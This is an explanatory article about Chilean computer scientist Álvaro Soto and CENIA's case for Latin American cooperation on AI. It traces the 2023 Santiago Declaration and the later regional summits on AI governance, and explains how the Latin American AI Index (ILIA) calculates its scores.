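# Álvaro Soto on regional AI governance and Latin American cooperation

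## Álvaro Soto, Chile's AI centre and the Santiago Declaration of 2023

Álvaro Soto is a Chilean computer scientist who directs CENIA, Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence. He argues that Latin American countries should build artificial intelligence together, openly sharing data, computing capacity and knowledge, because no single country in the region can provide the computing capacity that large AI models need. He made this argument in *Collaboration Could Be the Latin American Model for Artificial Intelligence*, a late 2025 interview with RedCLARA, the body that links the region's academic networks (RedCLARA, 2025).

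In October 2023, two years before that interview, twenty governments of the region signed the Santiago Declaration, which has some of the same aims as Soto's argument. Both come out of Santiago and are related, but they are not a single project.

### Soto's career and present post

Soto earned his doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, specialising in artificial intelligence and cognitive robotics. According to the speaker's biography *Álvaro Soto* (2025), from TICAL, RedCLARA's annual conference, he did research stays at the AI laboratories of Stanford and MIT and has published more than fifty papers. He is an associate professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile and also holds a post at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia. He co-founded Zippedi, a company that makes robots for shops and operates in six countries, including Chile, the United States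 and Japan. Chile's Ministry of Science gave him its 2021 award for the best technology-based venture. His engineering career is useful context for reading his argument beside a declaration written largely in the language of human rights.

He has headed CENIA since 2021, though there is a small doubt about his present title. In October 2026 the telecommunications outlet TeleSemana (2026) called him "director fundador" (founding director), which can also describe someone who has since left. But in June 2026 Silva (2026) called him the director in *El mundo va a cambiar en los próximos cinco años*, an interview for the Chilean newspaper Diario Financiero, and there appears to be no report of a successor. He was probably the first director and still holds the post.

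The official register does not settle the matter. In January 2026 Chile's civil registry issued a *Certificado de Directorio de Persona Jurídica sin Fines de Lucro* (Registro Civil, 2026), which lists the board members of a non-profit, and it names Soto as president of CENIA's board. Its information was last updated on 8 February 2022, when the board began a five-year term, so the certificate is good evidence for 2022 but rather weak evidence for 2026. It also concerns the presidency of the board, not the directorship.

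### What CENIA is and who pays for it

CENIA is a private non-profit corporation funded mainly by public research money. RedCLARA describes its creation as part of the national AI policy that Chile adopted in 2021, and the Ministry of Science has credited that policy with giving rise to research centres, funds and postgraduate scholarships. CENIA's public funding came through ANID, the state research agency, which has a programme of "basal" (core) finance for scientific centres of excellence. ANID's entry for the *Chilean National Center for Artificial Intelligence Research (CENIA)* (ANID, 2021) gives the term of the grant as 2021 to 2025.

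The Catholic University, the University of Chile, the Federico Santa María Technical University and Adolfo Ibáñez University hosted the new centre. Twelve companies had pledged support for the 2021 funding bid, according to CENIA's *Memoria Año 2022 Gestión de Investigación, Administrativa y Asuntos Económicos* (2023). The centre was at first attached to the Catholic University. It registered as a separate corporation in February 2022 and then worked to build its own administration. Each founding university has a seat on the board, as do Chilean industry, the principal investigators and the director. The board answers to the Ministry of Justice and the tax authority, and the centre's managers send ANID a financial report every quarter.

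CENIA's annual reports do not make clear how much of its income the centre earns itself. The *Memoria Año 2023 Gestión de Investigación, Administración y Asuntos Económicos* (CENIA, 2024) puts income from private sources and competitive public tenders at more than 22% of the total, up from 2% a year earlier and just above the target of 20%. The *Memoria Año 2024* (CENIA, 2025) reports about US$640,000 from technology transfer, meaning contracts to build AI systems for companies and public bodies. Its executive summary gives this sum as 27% "of the total", but a few pages later it is more than 27% of the centre's *basal* income. Both figures imply a base of roughly US$2.4 million. If that base is the state grant alone, the earned share of the two sums combined is closer to 21%, and it has grown little or not at all since 2023. In either case, the state was still paying for most of the centre's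 work.

CENIA has had regional ambitions since it was founded, but they have changed. In the ANID entry of 2021, its stated objective was to become a pillar for the development of AI in Chile and Latin America. The 2022 report was more competitive in one passage, where CENIA saw itself as privileged to be able to attract gifted students and researchers from other Latin American countries because the region had no similar centre. Drawing talent to Santiago is not obviously the same as sharing capacity with Bogotá or Asunción. By the 2024 report the emphasis had moved to partnerships, with more than ten countries helping to collect data for Latam-GPT, the regional language model that CENIA coordinates, though the centre's stated vision was still to become the leading AI organisation in Latin America. None of this counts against Soto's argument, but readers in other capitals may well notice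 that CENIA would gain from a regional programme run from Santiago.

Three international bodies recur in this story.

The first is ECLAC, the UN Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (CEPAL in Spanish), which is based in Santiago. It has backed CENIA's main publication, the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), since the first edition in 2023. That year, CENIA also reported that it had been chosen to lead the AI chapter of eLAC, the regional digital agenda, which CENIA describes as belonging to ECLAC and the European Union.

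CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, lends to and advises governments, and for some years has helped countries design national AI policies at their request. CENIA signed cooperation agreements with ECLAC and CAF in the period its 2024 report covers.

In 2021, the 193 states that then belonged to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a voluntary global standard. The Recommendation's principles include proportionality, non-discrimination, privacy, transparency, and human oversight of automated decisions. It comes with two practical tools, an ethical impact assessment and the Readiness Assessment Methodology. *Chile* (UNESCO, 2023), UNESCO's report on the country, describes the methodology as a diagnostic tool. A government works through a questionnaire to find out how prepared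 it is to use AI ethically. The Recommendation gives governments a common vocabulary and a way to examine themselves, but not the computers or data that Soto thinks the region most needs to pool.

### The summit of October 2023

The Recommendation was the starting point for the ministers and senior officials who met in Santiago on 23 and 24 October 2023. Chile's Ministry of Science convened the meeting with UNESCO and CAF. Aisén Etcheverry, then the science minister, said on the first day that the main aim was to set up a body through which the region could have "a common voice" on AI, as Mediabanco (2023) reported from a ministry release. The United Nations was due to present a proposal on AI governance before the end of the year, and she told the press it would be historic if Latin America could come to those talks as a bloc.

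Eighteen countries were present at the opening, and Cuba and Ecuador had joined them by the end, making twenty signatories. Radio Nuevo Mundo, in *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023), names the other eighteen as Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, Uruguay and Venezuela. The signatories span a wide political range and include the region's two largest economies, Brazil and Mexico. Bolivia and Panama did not sign, although CENIA had covered both in its first index two months earlier.

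The *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) of the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe is four pages long. It opens with fourteen recitals, which give the signatories' reasons, followed by eleven numbered points under the heading "we proclaim" and a short list of decisions. ECLAC's Santiago Declaration of November 2024 is a separate document.

In recital 14, the ministers warn that developing countries, including their capacities and priorities, have been absent or badly represented in the global coordination and governance of technology. A footnote traces this warning to the UN Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, so the complaint was not unique to Latin America. In recital 2, the ministers call it urgent to build the region's cultures into AI made for the region. They want its people to take part in research and development, not merely to supply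 raw data or label it by hand for little return. A footnote to this passage cites a declaration on AI and Latin America issued in Montevideo in March 2023, which is separate from the ministerial declaration adopted there in October 2024.

Four of the numbered points directly concern regional cooperation. Point 8 is about diplomacy, and how countries could benefit from coordinating their positions on the future of AI so that they can make their own decisions about it. Point 9 is about the conditions for innovation and for "endogenous" (home-grown) solutions. In point 10, the ministers favour better governance of the data used to train AI systems, and investment in ways to exchange data safely, fairly and legally. Point 11 covers shared infrastructure and compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models.

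Sharing compute is harder than agreeing on a position for a UN meeting, which twenty governments can do with some officials' time. Someone has to buy the machines, someone has to house them and pay for the electricity, and everyone has to accept a rule about whose work runs first. Soto's argument is mainly about this more expensive kind of cooperation.

### What the signatories bound themselves to do

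The declaration is a political text, with no provision for ratification and no procedure for dealing with a country that does nothing. "Binding" can therefore only mean that a government has publicly committed to a specific act. The following translations show that the verbs vary considerably in how binding they are in this limited sense.

| Provision | Operative words | What a signatory has to do |
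|---|---|---|
| Point 1: national AI policies | countries "will take into account" | Consider UNESCO's principles and tools when making policy |
| Point 2: new laws | countries "agree to begin an analysis" | Study whether new laws are needed |
| Point 8: coordinated positions | countries "may benefit from" them | Nothing specific |
| Point 9: home-grown solutions | "it is indispensable to ensure" the conditions | Nothing specific |
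| Point 10: data exchange | "it is positive" to strengthen and invest | Nothing specific |
| Point 11: shared compute | "it is advisable to promote" it | Nothing specific |
| Decision: working group | "to approve the establishment" | Take part in the group |
| Decision: contact person | countries "commit" to the appointment | Name one official |

The ministers used firm verbs for meetings and appointments, but advisory language where cooperation would cost real money. Their wording on compute was especially mild, *es conveniente promover* ("it is advisable to promote"). Declarations of this sort seem always to read this way, and it still seems worthwhile that twenty governments mentioned shared compute in 2023. Anyone who later wanted to propose a shared computing facility could quote the declaration, although it provided no funding for one.

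The most concrete outcome was a working group set up "with a view to" creating an intergovernmental council on AI for Latin America and the Caribbean, a permanent body that would strengthen the region's capacities within the framework of the UNESCO Recommendation. The governments chose Chile to lead the group and asked it to call a working meeting in the first half of 2024. The decisions contain no other date, so the council has no deadline, and they do not specify its membership, voting rules, secretariat or funding. The governments decided only to consider asking UNESCO and CAF to support the group for two years.

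Official publicity was more confident than the declaration. The ministry's release on the opening day, before anyone had signed, referred to the council "that will be created" as a result of the meeting. Two days later, InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) kept closer to the text, reporting an agreement to form a working group. The difference matters because a working group can meet, report and dissolve without a council ever being created. Taking the matter further was left to later summits, beginning with Montevideo in October 2024.

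### Soto's connection with the text

Soto appears to have made no public statement at the summit or about the declaration. There is also no sign that CENIA helped draft the text, which does not mention the centre. The footnotes cite UN and UNESCO documents and the Montevideo statement of March 2023, and the closing thanks go to UNESCO, CAF and the Chilean government, particularly its science and foreign ministries. Publicity from the ministry and InvestChile mentions CENIA only as the producer of an index that ranked Chile well.

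CENIA's own account of its policy work also suggests that it had no part in the declaration. In its 2024 report, CENIA credits Soto with helping to update Chile's national AI policy, advising committees of the interior and science ministries, and testifying in the Senate on the bill to regulate AI. The same passage mentions that the centre joined a network of the Organization of American States in November 2023, but not the summit held the month before. CENIA records its influence so readily that it would probably have mentioned any role in the declaration.

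There is circumstantial evidence on the other side, as Soto certainly had access to the people who organised the summit. He attended when Etcheverry brought the experts behind the 2021 AI policy back together to discuss ChatGPT and its consequences, according to Mediabanco. In August 2023, two months before the summit, both men spoke on the same morning at ECLAC's headquarters. The programme from CEPAL (2023) lists the minister at half past nine, on AI and scientific development in Latin America, and Soto fifty minutes later, presenting the first index. CAF supported that index and UNESCO gave technical assistance, as ECLAC noted at the time. Both organisations went on to run the summit with the ministry.

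Soto may have influenced the minister's thinking, she may have influenced his, or both may have picked up ideas that were already common in the region. We can't tell which from the fact that they knew each other, or from his interview with RedCLARA, which took place two years after the declaration. Soto and the signatories share the aims of developing home-grown technology and pooling data and compute, but that doesn't make the declaration his work. It is the work of the governments that negotiated it.

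## What governments agreed after Santiago, from Montevideo in 2024 to Santo Domingo in 2026

Between August 2024 and June 2026, governments of the region adopted four more texts on AI. The declarations of Montevideo and Santo Domingo came from the same series of ministerial summits on AI ethics as the 2023 Santiago Declaration, and UNESCO and CAF supported both meetings. Another text came from a separate ministerial meeting that Colombia hosted in Cartagena. The fourth, a second Santiago Declaration, came from one of ECLAC's own conferences on digital policy, held in November 2024. The summits and ECLAC have each had their own working group on AI.

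### Cartagena, August 2024

Ministers and senior officials from seventeen countries met in Cartagena on 8 and 9 August 2024. In the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), they mostly promised to exchange good practice, for instance on using AI in schools and public services, and on building general-purpose models in Spanish and Portuguese with data that reflect the region's cultures. The commitments have no deadlines, and the ministers put nobody in charge of them.

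In Cartagena the ministers went a little further on diplomacy than in Santiago in 2023, where they had only observed that countries might benefit from coordinated positions. They now undertook to promote dialogue aimed at agreeing on such positions in international forums on AI. They had in mind the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that member states adopted that September. Cuba, one of the seventeen countries, entered a reservation against the paragraph acknowledging the support of international organisations because, it said, some of them do not represent every country in the region. It did not name them, but the organisations acknowledged include the Organization of American States, in which Cuba has not taken part for decades.

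### Montevideo, October 2024

The second summit on AI ethics took place in Montevideo on 3 and 4 October 2024. In the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), ministers approved a roadmap, decided to hold the summit every year and made the 2023 working group "a space for permanent dialogue". Uruguay took over leadership of the group from Chile, and UNESCO and CAF offered to keep supporting it as technical secretariat. The ministers stressed each country's power to set its own policies according to its interests and priorities, so the declaration does not commit them to harmonising their laws.

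The *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) sets out eleven pieces of work in five areas: governance and regulation, skills and the future of work, vulnerable groups, the environment, and infrastructure. Most are studies, guides or training. Under governance, for example, countries planned to map the region's existing AI rules, develop a method for drafting new ones and bring national institutions together on AI-driven disinformation, especially around elections. Other items include workshops for government leaders and a study of racism in AI used for public security. The time limit was twelve months, though a footnote allows longer for guidelines on governing training data.

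The governments and the working group share the lead on the eleven items, while UNESCO and CAF provide technical help and money. Subgroups of interested countries settle the details, and no single country is responsible for any item.

The third summit missed the annual schedule. In mid-September 2025, the organisers still planned to hold it on 2 and 3 October, according to Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025), but it took place almost nine months later. There seems to be no public explanation for the delay. For most of the delay, the region's twelve-month roadmap had expired and no new one had replaced it.

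### ECLAC's Santiago Declaration, November 2024

A month after Montevideo, on 7 and 8 November 2024, twenty-two countries of the region attended ECLAC's ninth ministerial conference on the information society. In ECLAC's *Santiago Declaration* (2024), they adopted eLAC2026, the latest edition of the regional digital agenda, which covers broadband, cybersecurity and online public services as well as AI. CEPAL's *Informe de la Novena Conferencia Ministerial sobre la Sociedad de la Información* (2025) lists ten numerical targets for the region by 2026, each with a baseline. The only target about AI is for six countries to rank as "pioneers" in ILIA, CENIA's index, up from three in 2023.

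Governments also adopted the objective of sharing software, AI models and data using open standards. This is perhaps the closest their agreements in these years came to Soto's argument for open sharing, although they set no target for it. An elected group of presiding officers, national contact persons and working groups are responsible for follow-up, with ECLAC as technical secretariat. Brazil offered to host the next conference in 2026.

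In Montevideo, the ministers asked for coordination with eLAC, partly to avoid duplicating effort. The region still has two sets of ministerial meetings, contact persons and working groups that deal with AI, and mostly the same governments have to staff both.

### Santo Domingo, June 2026

The third summit met in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026. More than twenty countries agreed to its declaration, according to SciDev.Net's report *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026). The OECD's summary of the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) describes the new roadmap, for 2026–2027, as a transition from planning to implementation. The roadmap keeps its predecessor's five areas and twelve-month horizon, which puts the deadline around June 2027.

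Its main new element is a regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI, with a playbook for responding quickly to incidents. Governments also plan an open online course on gender and AI. The working group must monitor progress and update the list of outputs. The ministers made the summits annual, as they had in Montevideo.

Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning at Uruguay's University of the Republic who did not attend, told SciDev.Net that the word "sovereignty" is missing from the agreement. In 2024, the Montevideo ministers had called a common roadmap an instrument to strengthen "the digital sovereignty of our region", and eLAC2026 links computing capacity to digital sovereignty. Nobody seems to have explained the omission, and it may mean little, but sovereignty in Lecumberry's sense (using knowledge produced by and for the region) is close to what Soto wants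 from cooperation.

Gisselle Burbano, UNESCO's regional head of AI ethics, told SciDev.Net that the most important measure for UNESCO is how many countries turn these commitments into concrete public policies. The ministers in Montevideo wanted every country to go through UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology. Eight countries in the region published their assessments after April 2025, bringing the total to at least fourteen, according to a Center for AI and Digital Policy count cited in Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), a position paper from thirty civil society organisations and academic institutions. An assessment is only preparation for policy, but it is a concrete result, and probably the best documented one.

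### What became of the council and of shared compute

| Meeting | Intergovernmental council | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Santiago, October 2023 | Governments set up a working group to prepare it | Ministers find it "advisable to promote" sharing |
| Cartagena, August 2024 | Ministers acknowledge the working group | Ministers will encourage exchanges, which may cover compute |
| Montevideo, October 2024 | Working group becomes a permanent forum | Countries plan a study of demand, shared use and financing |
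| ECLAC, November 2024 | Not part of this process | Countries aim to invest in more compute, without a target figure |
| Santo Domingo, June 2026 | Working group becomes the permanent coordination body | Countries plan studies and workshops on infrastructure, and a regional data infrastructure standard |

Governments appear never to have set up the council, though they did not announce that they had dropped it. Neither the Montevideo declaration nor the OECD's summary of the Santo Domingo text mentions it. The group that was supposed to prepare the council became permanent in its place.

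It is hard to judge how much the region lost by this, because the ministers of 2023 never specified what the council would be able to do. The working group, supported by two international organisations, now meets and monitors the roadmap, which may be most of what a council would have done. But it does not seem to have a mandate to speak for the region, which was the purpose of the council that Chile's science minister emphasised in 2023.

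Governments have made some progress on compute, but slowly. The Montevideo study was to measure current and potential demand for high-performance computing, identify what would allow countries to share centres, and look at ways of paying for them. A regional facility could not be planned without those answers. But the study does not seem to be publicly available, and governments have put further studies of infrastructure into the 2026 roadmap. After almost three years, they had not committed in these texts to buying or jointly running any machine. eLAC2026 refers to the computing capacity "of the countries", which could just as well mean separate national investments.

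### Which countries signed

The membership changed from one meeting to the next. Six of the twenty countries that signed in 2023 were missing from Cartagena: El Salvador, Jamaica, Mexico, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Venezuela. Curaçao, Guyana and Panama joined.

The Montevideo declaration has no list of signatories. In its entry for the declaration of the 2023 Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe, the OECD's policy database links fifteen countries to the Montevideo text: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, Curaçao, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Panama, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. But twenty countries attended, according to Dominican Today's *Dominican Republic to host third AI Ethics Ministerial Summit* (2024). Either the OECD's list is incomplete or some governments attended without endorsing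 the declaration.

Ten governments appear on all four lists from 2023 and 2024, counting attendance at ECLAC's conference: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Honduras, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. Mexico appears on all but the Cartagena list.

Argentina signed in Santiago and took part in Cartagena, but is absent from the Montevideo list and from ECLAC's attendance record a month later. There is no official explanation. The change of government in December 2023 may be part of the reason. Maia Levy Daniel (2025), in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, notes that the new government favours leaving AI unregulated, in the hope of drawing investment and making Argentina an "AI hub". But the change of government cannot be the whole explanation, because the same administration was in office when Argentina joined the Cartagena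 declaration, eight weeks before Montevideo. SciDev.Net and the OECD do not name the countries that took part in Santo Domingo, so it is unclear whether Argentina came back.

### The common voice in Delhi and Geneva

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was an early opportunity for Latin America to act together. Governments at the summit adopted the New Delhi Declaration, a nonbinding text that both the United States and China endorsed (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). It should have been easy to sign, since the endorsers did little more than recognise the importance of affordable access to AI resources and take note of several voluntary frameworks.

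India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists ninety-two endorsers, thirteen of them from Latin America and the Caribbean: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Guyana, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago. Ten of the twenty governments that had signed in Santiago are on the list. Uruguay, which had taken over the regional working group, is missing, and so is the Dominican Republic, which was about to host the next summit.

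Countries missing from the list did not necessarily refuse to sign. About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), which means many attended without endorsing the declaration. Costa Rica and Guatemala endorsed it only after the summit had ended, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Slow paperwork may explain some of the absences, but the region still did not endorse the text as a bloc.

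In Inversor Latam's *Soberanía tecnológica en la era de la IA* (October 2026), the director of an organisation called INARIA warns that it is dangerous for Argentina to have "rejected" the Delhi declaration. The body of the article reports only that Argentina had not signed it. The article gives no official reason, and there seems to be none elsewhere. Hostility to regulation would be a weak reason, since the declaration regulates nothing and the United States endorsed it despite having turned towards deregulation in 2025.

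A country could support both the Delhi text and the Kyoto Vision, a White House-backed initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Chile had endorsed the Delhi text and is also one of the Kyoto Vision's seventeen members. The article contrasts the two, but the fact that Argentina joined the Kyoto Vision on 4 October 2026 does not explain why it stayed out of Delhi.

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres said the dialogue brought all countries to the same table for the first time (United Nations, 2026). The Santiago ministers had wanted coordinated positions for meetings like this, and the Santo Domingo summit had ended ten days earlier, but the region's governments do not appear to have presented a joint position.

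Globethics' *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes how thirty civil society organisations from ten countries prepared their proposals through a survey, an online meeting on 19 June and a meeting in Santo Domingo on 24 June, the day before the ministers convened. The paper represents those organisations, not any government. They asked for shared high-performance computing open to countries with less capacity of their own, a regional innovation fund and common negotiating positions. They also said that the region has few representatives in the bodies that write technical standards and that its coordination is still at an early stage.

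Flavio Salazar Onfray (2026) came to a similar view in *La inteligencia artificial desde el Sur Global*, an August column in the Chilean outlet El Dínamo. He argues that the region has experience to offer the world, for example in social protection and public health, but that its voice will remain fragmented until cooperation becomes stronger. He favours coordination and is criticising its absence, and the record in Delhi and Geneva supports him.

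### Arguments for and against coordinated rules

In Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* (2025), Levy Yeyati warns that differing national laws encourage firms to place their activities wherever the rules are weakest. He also argues that many countries lack the experts and resources to audit AI systems or enforce a law. He proposes a Latin American governance network, modelled on bodies such as the Pan American Health Organization, to help align rules, share technical capacity and run joint pilot projects. That model is considerably more ambitious than the current working group, since the health organisation has its own staff and budget.

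Levy Daniel is more concerned with safety. AI models can give misleading answers in Spanish, and companies train them on personal data from countries where legal protection is weaker than in the European Union. Regional agreements could give governments common definitions of such risks and be a starting point for regional AI safety institutes, which individual countries may lack the resources to set up. She welcomes the Montevideo roadmap's practical approach but notes that it does not address AI safety.

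She also acknowledges that a new administration can disregard what the last one signed, which is not uncommon in the region, and that the agreements have no enforcement mechanism. Countries also disagree on regulation, with Brazil leaning towards it and Argentina away from it.

The disagreement between Brazil and Argentina is probably also the hardest problem for Levy Yeyati's proposal. A country that hopes to attract investment by having fewer rules than its neighbours wants the arbitrage that worries him, so an appeal to the common interest gives it little reason to join. Governments can share compute or data even if they disagree about regulation, so Soto's argument could hold even if the case for coordinated laws fails.

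Summits may also be less necessary for aligning laws than their supporters assume. Levy Daniel points out that most of the region's bills already borrow from the EU's AI Act, particularly its method of sorting systems by level of risk. That could bring national laws closer together without regional negotiation. However, she doubts that the model is good enough, as civil society groups have argued that a risk-based law tolerates some harm to human rights. She also thinks most of the bills will never pass.

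### The part played by Soto and CENIA

Soto does not appear to have spoken at any of the four meetings or commented publicly on their declarations. ECLAC's report on the November 2024 conference lists neither him nor CENIA among Chile's delegates or the panellists, although the director of RedCLARA was on a panel about inequality.

CENIA did have an official role in ECLAC's process. With Chile's science ministry and AGESIC, Uruguay's digital government agency, it coordinated the working group on AI under the previous digital agenda (CEPAL, *Grupo de trabajo sobre Inteligencia Artificial*, 2024). The group was a forum for technical debate, due to run until the ministerial conference of November 2024. Its tasks included mapping AI use in the public sector and revising ILIA for the 2024 edition. The arrangement was slightly awkward because CENIA helped run the group that reviewed its own index,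 and the conference then adopted a target based on that index. However, ECLAC was involved throughout, and nothing suggests that CENIA proposed the target.

CENIA seems to have influenced the ethics summits through its publications. The Montevideo roadmap cites the 2023 edition of ILIA for the claim that the region invests too little in cloud computing and has few computing centres, which is part of the stated case for the infrastructure work. More recently, CENIA has partnered with UNESCO, CAF and ECLAC on a regional observatory on AI in education, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO to unveil AI in education observatory*.

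## Soto's argument for cooperation and the Latin American AI index

Soto made his fullest public case for cooperation in the interview with RedCLARA, shortly before he spoke at the TICAL conference in November 2025. Some of his evidence comes from CENIA's index, ILIA, so his argument depends partly on how good the index is.

### The argument in Soto's words

Soto argues that Latin American countries can create joint projects more easily because they share languages, history and culture, and face similar problems in areas such as education and security.

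He then argues that the region is moving too slowly. He says that the Dominican Republic has improved its connectivity and Costa Rica its training, and that more governments are prioritizing a national AI strategy. But he also sees "a lack of urgency", and says that some of the strategies lack the funding to act quickly. Europe, Asia and North America are advancing so fast, he argues, that the gap is widening.

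Soto also compares the approaches of the richer powers, which he analysed with the Peruvian researcher Omar Flores for the 2025 index. The United States protects its big technology companies and gives them incentives. China combines state protection with extensive access to data and some open-source collaboration. Europe emphasises regulation and "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers. Soto believes Latin America's model should be collaboration and open sharing.

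To support his case for openness, Soto argues that open access to technology and data drove much of AI's growth over the past two decades. His examples include PyTorch and TensorFlow, free software that programmers use to build and train AI models. Countries that similarly pooled their resources could support large models together and share what they learned.

Soto's argument better explains why a small country would want to cooperate than why Brazil would. Brazil and Mexico have 68% of the region's active AI researchers, and five countries have 87%, according to *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026). The larger countries would probably contribute more than they gained, at least at first. They may have other reasons to take part, such as diplomatic influence, but Soto did not discuss them in the interview.

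### Prosperity, jobs and control

Soto told RedCLARA that he is "not particularly concerned" about whether the region becomes a global superpower. He hopes AI will make people there happier and more prosperous, and that everyone will benefit, not just a select few.

This modest aim of prosperity makes his argument more realistic, but countries might achieve much of it by using AI systems built elsewhere. The region is already an eager user. ECLAC estimates that it accounts for 14% of the world's visits to AI tools, compared with 11% of its internet users. Soto wants Latin Americans to participate in the AI revolution and not just watch it, which is a reason to build systems as well as buy them. It is an open question how much prosperity would depend on building them.

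One of Soto's main worries is the labour market. He calls AI systems "cognitive tractors" because he expects them to take over many mental tasks, as tractors replaced hoes and rakes on farms. He cares whether society as a whole gains from the change. He gave no estimate of job losses and proposed no specific policy for dealing with them.

He also considers public concerns about AI legitimate and says people must keep the technology under control, as a means to an end. He seems to mean its social purpose more than the technical problem of AI systems that act against their operators' wishes. That problem comes up in the foreword to the 2025 index, which he signed with its executive director, Rodrigo Durán. They call for rigorous assessment of whether generative AI reasons reliably, is safe and is aligned with human objectives. They also complain that the region often prioritizes regulatory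 debates that may hinder useful technology. Soto may therefore be more comfortable with testing than with regulation, though a few lines in a foreword are thin evidence.

At the launch of the 2026 index, Soto described AI as part of a computing revolution that began eighty years ago and asked how countries in the region should teach people about it, according to TeleSemana.

### Does the success of PyTorch and TensorFlow support his case?

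Google released TensorFlow, and Facebook, now Meta, released PyTorch. Both companies could afford to give the software away because they earned their money elsewhere. They kept their data centres and most of their user data. Soto credits large companies with creating such tools and academia with developing them further.

The two examples show that openness spreads a technology quickly and helps people who could not have paid for it, but not that a region with little money can produce something equally important by being open. Soto's account of China does not show this either, since he describes openness there alongside state protection and plentiful data. Europe's AI factories are also a form of cooperation, but the European Union and its member states pay for them from large public budgets.

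A better precedent might be scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library that grew largely out of French public research. CENIA uses it to estimate missing data for ILIA. But a large language model needs far more expensive equipment than the ordinary computers that run scikit-learn.

ILIA offers some evidence that poorer countries can contribute to open-source software, though contributing code is much cheaper and easier than training a large model. Soto and colleagues report that in 2025 Honduras performed strongly on the productivity of its open-source software, El Salvador on quality and Cuba on relevance. Chile, which leads the index overall, came only fourteenth for productivity and twelfth for quality.

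### How ILIA turns data into a score

ILIA has three dimensions. The first, enabling factors, covers infrastructure, data and human talent. The second covers research, development and adoption, from scientific papers to the use of chatbots. The third, governance, covers national strategies, international engagement and regulation. The 2025 edition has more than a hundred sub-indicators across these dimensions.

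The method is in the annex to the country profiles, Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026), *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025*. The team first adjusts many of the raw figures for the size of the country, usually by dividing by population. It then converts each sub-indicator to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

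For costs and delays, where less is better, the scale runs the other way.

Unicorns, private start-ups worth more than a billion dollars, are a simple example. In the 2024 data, Brazil had seventeen and Chile two, or about 0.08 and 0.10 per million inhabitants. Chile's figure was the highest in the region and several countries had none, so Chile gets 100 and Brazil should get about 80.

When data are missing, the team estimates them from related indicators or uses the value from a country with a similar income per head. For research spending, it gave the Dominican Republic the same score as Guatemala because the two have similar numbers of patent applications per head. The estimates are reasonable, but they make small differences between countries less meaningful.

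A simple average of the sub-indicators gives each indicator's score, and fixed weights do the rest. This is how Chile reached 70.56 in 2025:

| Dimension and weight | Chile's scores and their weights | Dimension score | Points in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling factors, 40% | Infrastructure 63.81 (45%), data 65.77 (25%), talent 66.75 (30%) | 65.18 | 26.07 |
| Research, development and adoption, 35% | Research 82.18 (40%), innovation and development 50.15 (30%), adoption 65.79 (30%) | 67.65 | 23.68 |
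| Governance, 25% | Vision and institutions 94.44 (50%), international engagement 62.50 (20%), regulation 78.39 (30%) | 83.24 | 20.81 |
| Total | | | 70.56 |

### What CENIA and ECLAC contribute

Soto coordinated the 2025 edition of the index with three CENIA colleagues and three ECLAC officials, so its findings are not simply his opinions. CENIA supplies the core team, including the technical coordinator and the data analyst. ECLAC collected and analysed the data on national AI strategies, partly through a survey of contacts in each country. It also publishes the results as United Nations documents and hosts the launches, though a disclaimer says the opinions are the authors' own and may differ from the UN's.

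The European Union financed the 2025 edition. In the acknowledgements, Soto and two colleagues also credit Google and Amazon Web Services as essential to keeping the index going. The report includes favourable case studies of both companies' products. There is no sign that either company influenced the scores, but the connection is relevant, particularly to the foreword's criticism of regulatory debates.

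### The results, and whether years can be compared

The first edition of the index, in August 2023, covered twelve countries. CENIA's *ILIA 2024* (2024) has nineteen country profiles, and the 2026 edition added Trinidad and Tobago to make twenty.

| Edition | Countries | Chile | Brazil | Uruguay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, as published | 19 | 73.07 | 69.30 | 64.98 |
| 2024, as corrected | 19 | 70.19 | 64.27 | 61.22 |
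| 2025 | 19 | 70.56 | about 67.4 | 62.32 |
| 2026 | 20 | 71.4 | 68.4 | 67 |

The scores in the table do not establish that all three countries are improving steadily. Soto and colleagues warn that the 2024 and 2025 scores are "not directly comparable". The 2025 edition added 28 sub-indicators and used new sources for some of the old ones. Chile's score for data rose from 48.32 to 65.77 in a year when the data source changed, so some of that rise may not reflect any change in Chile.

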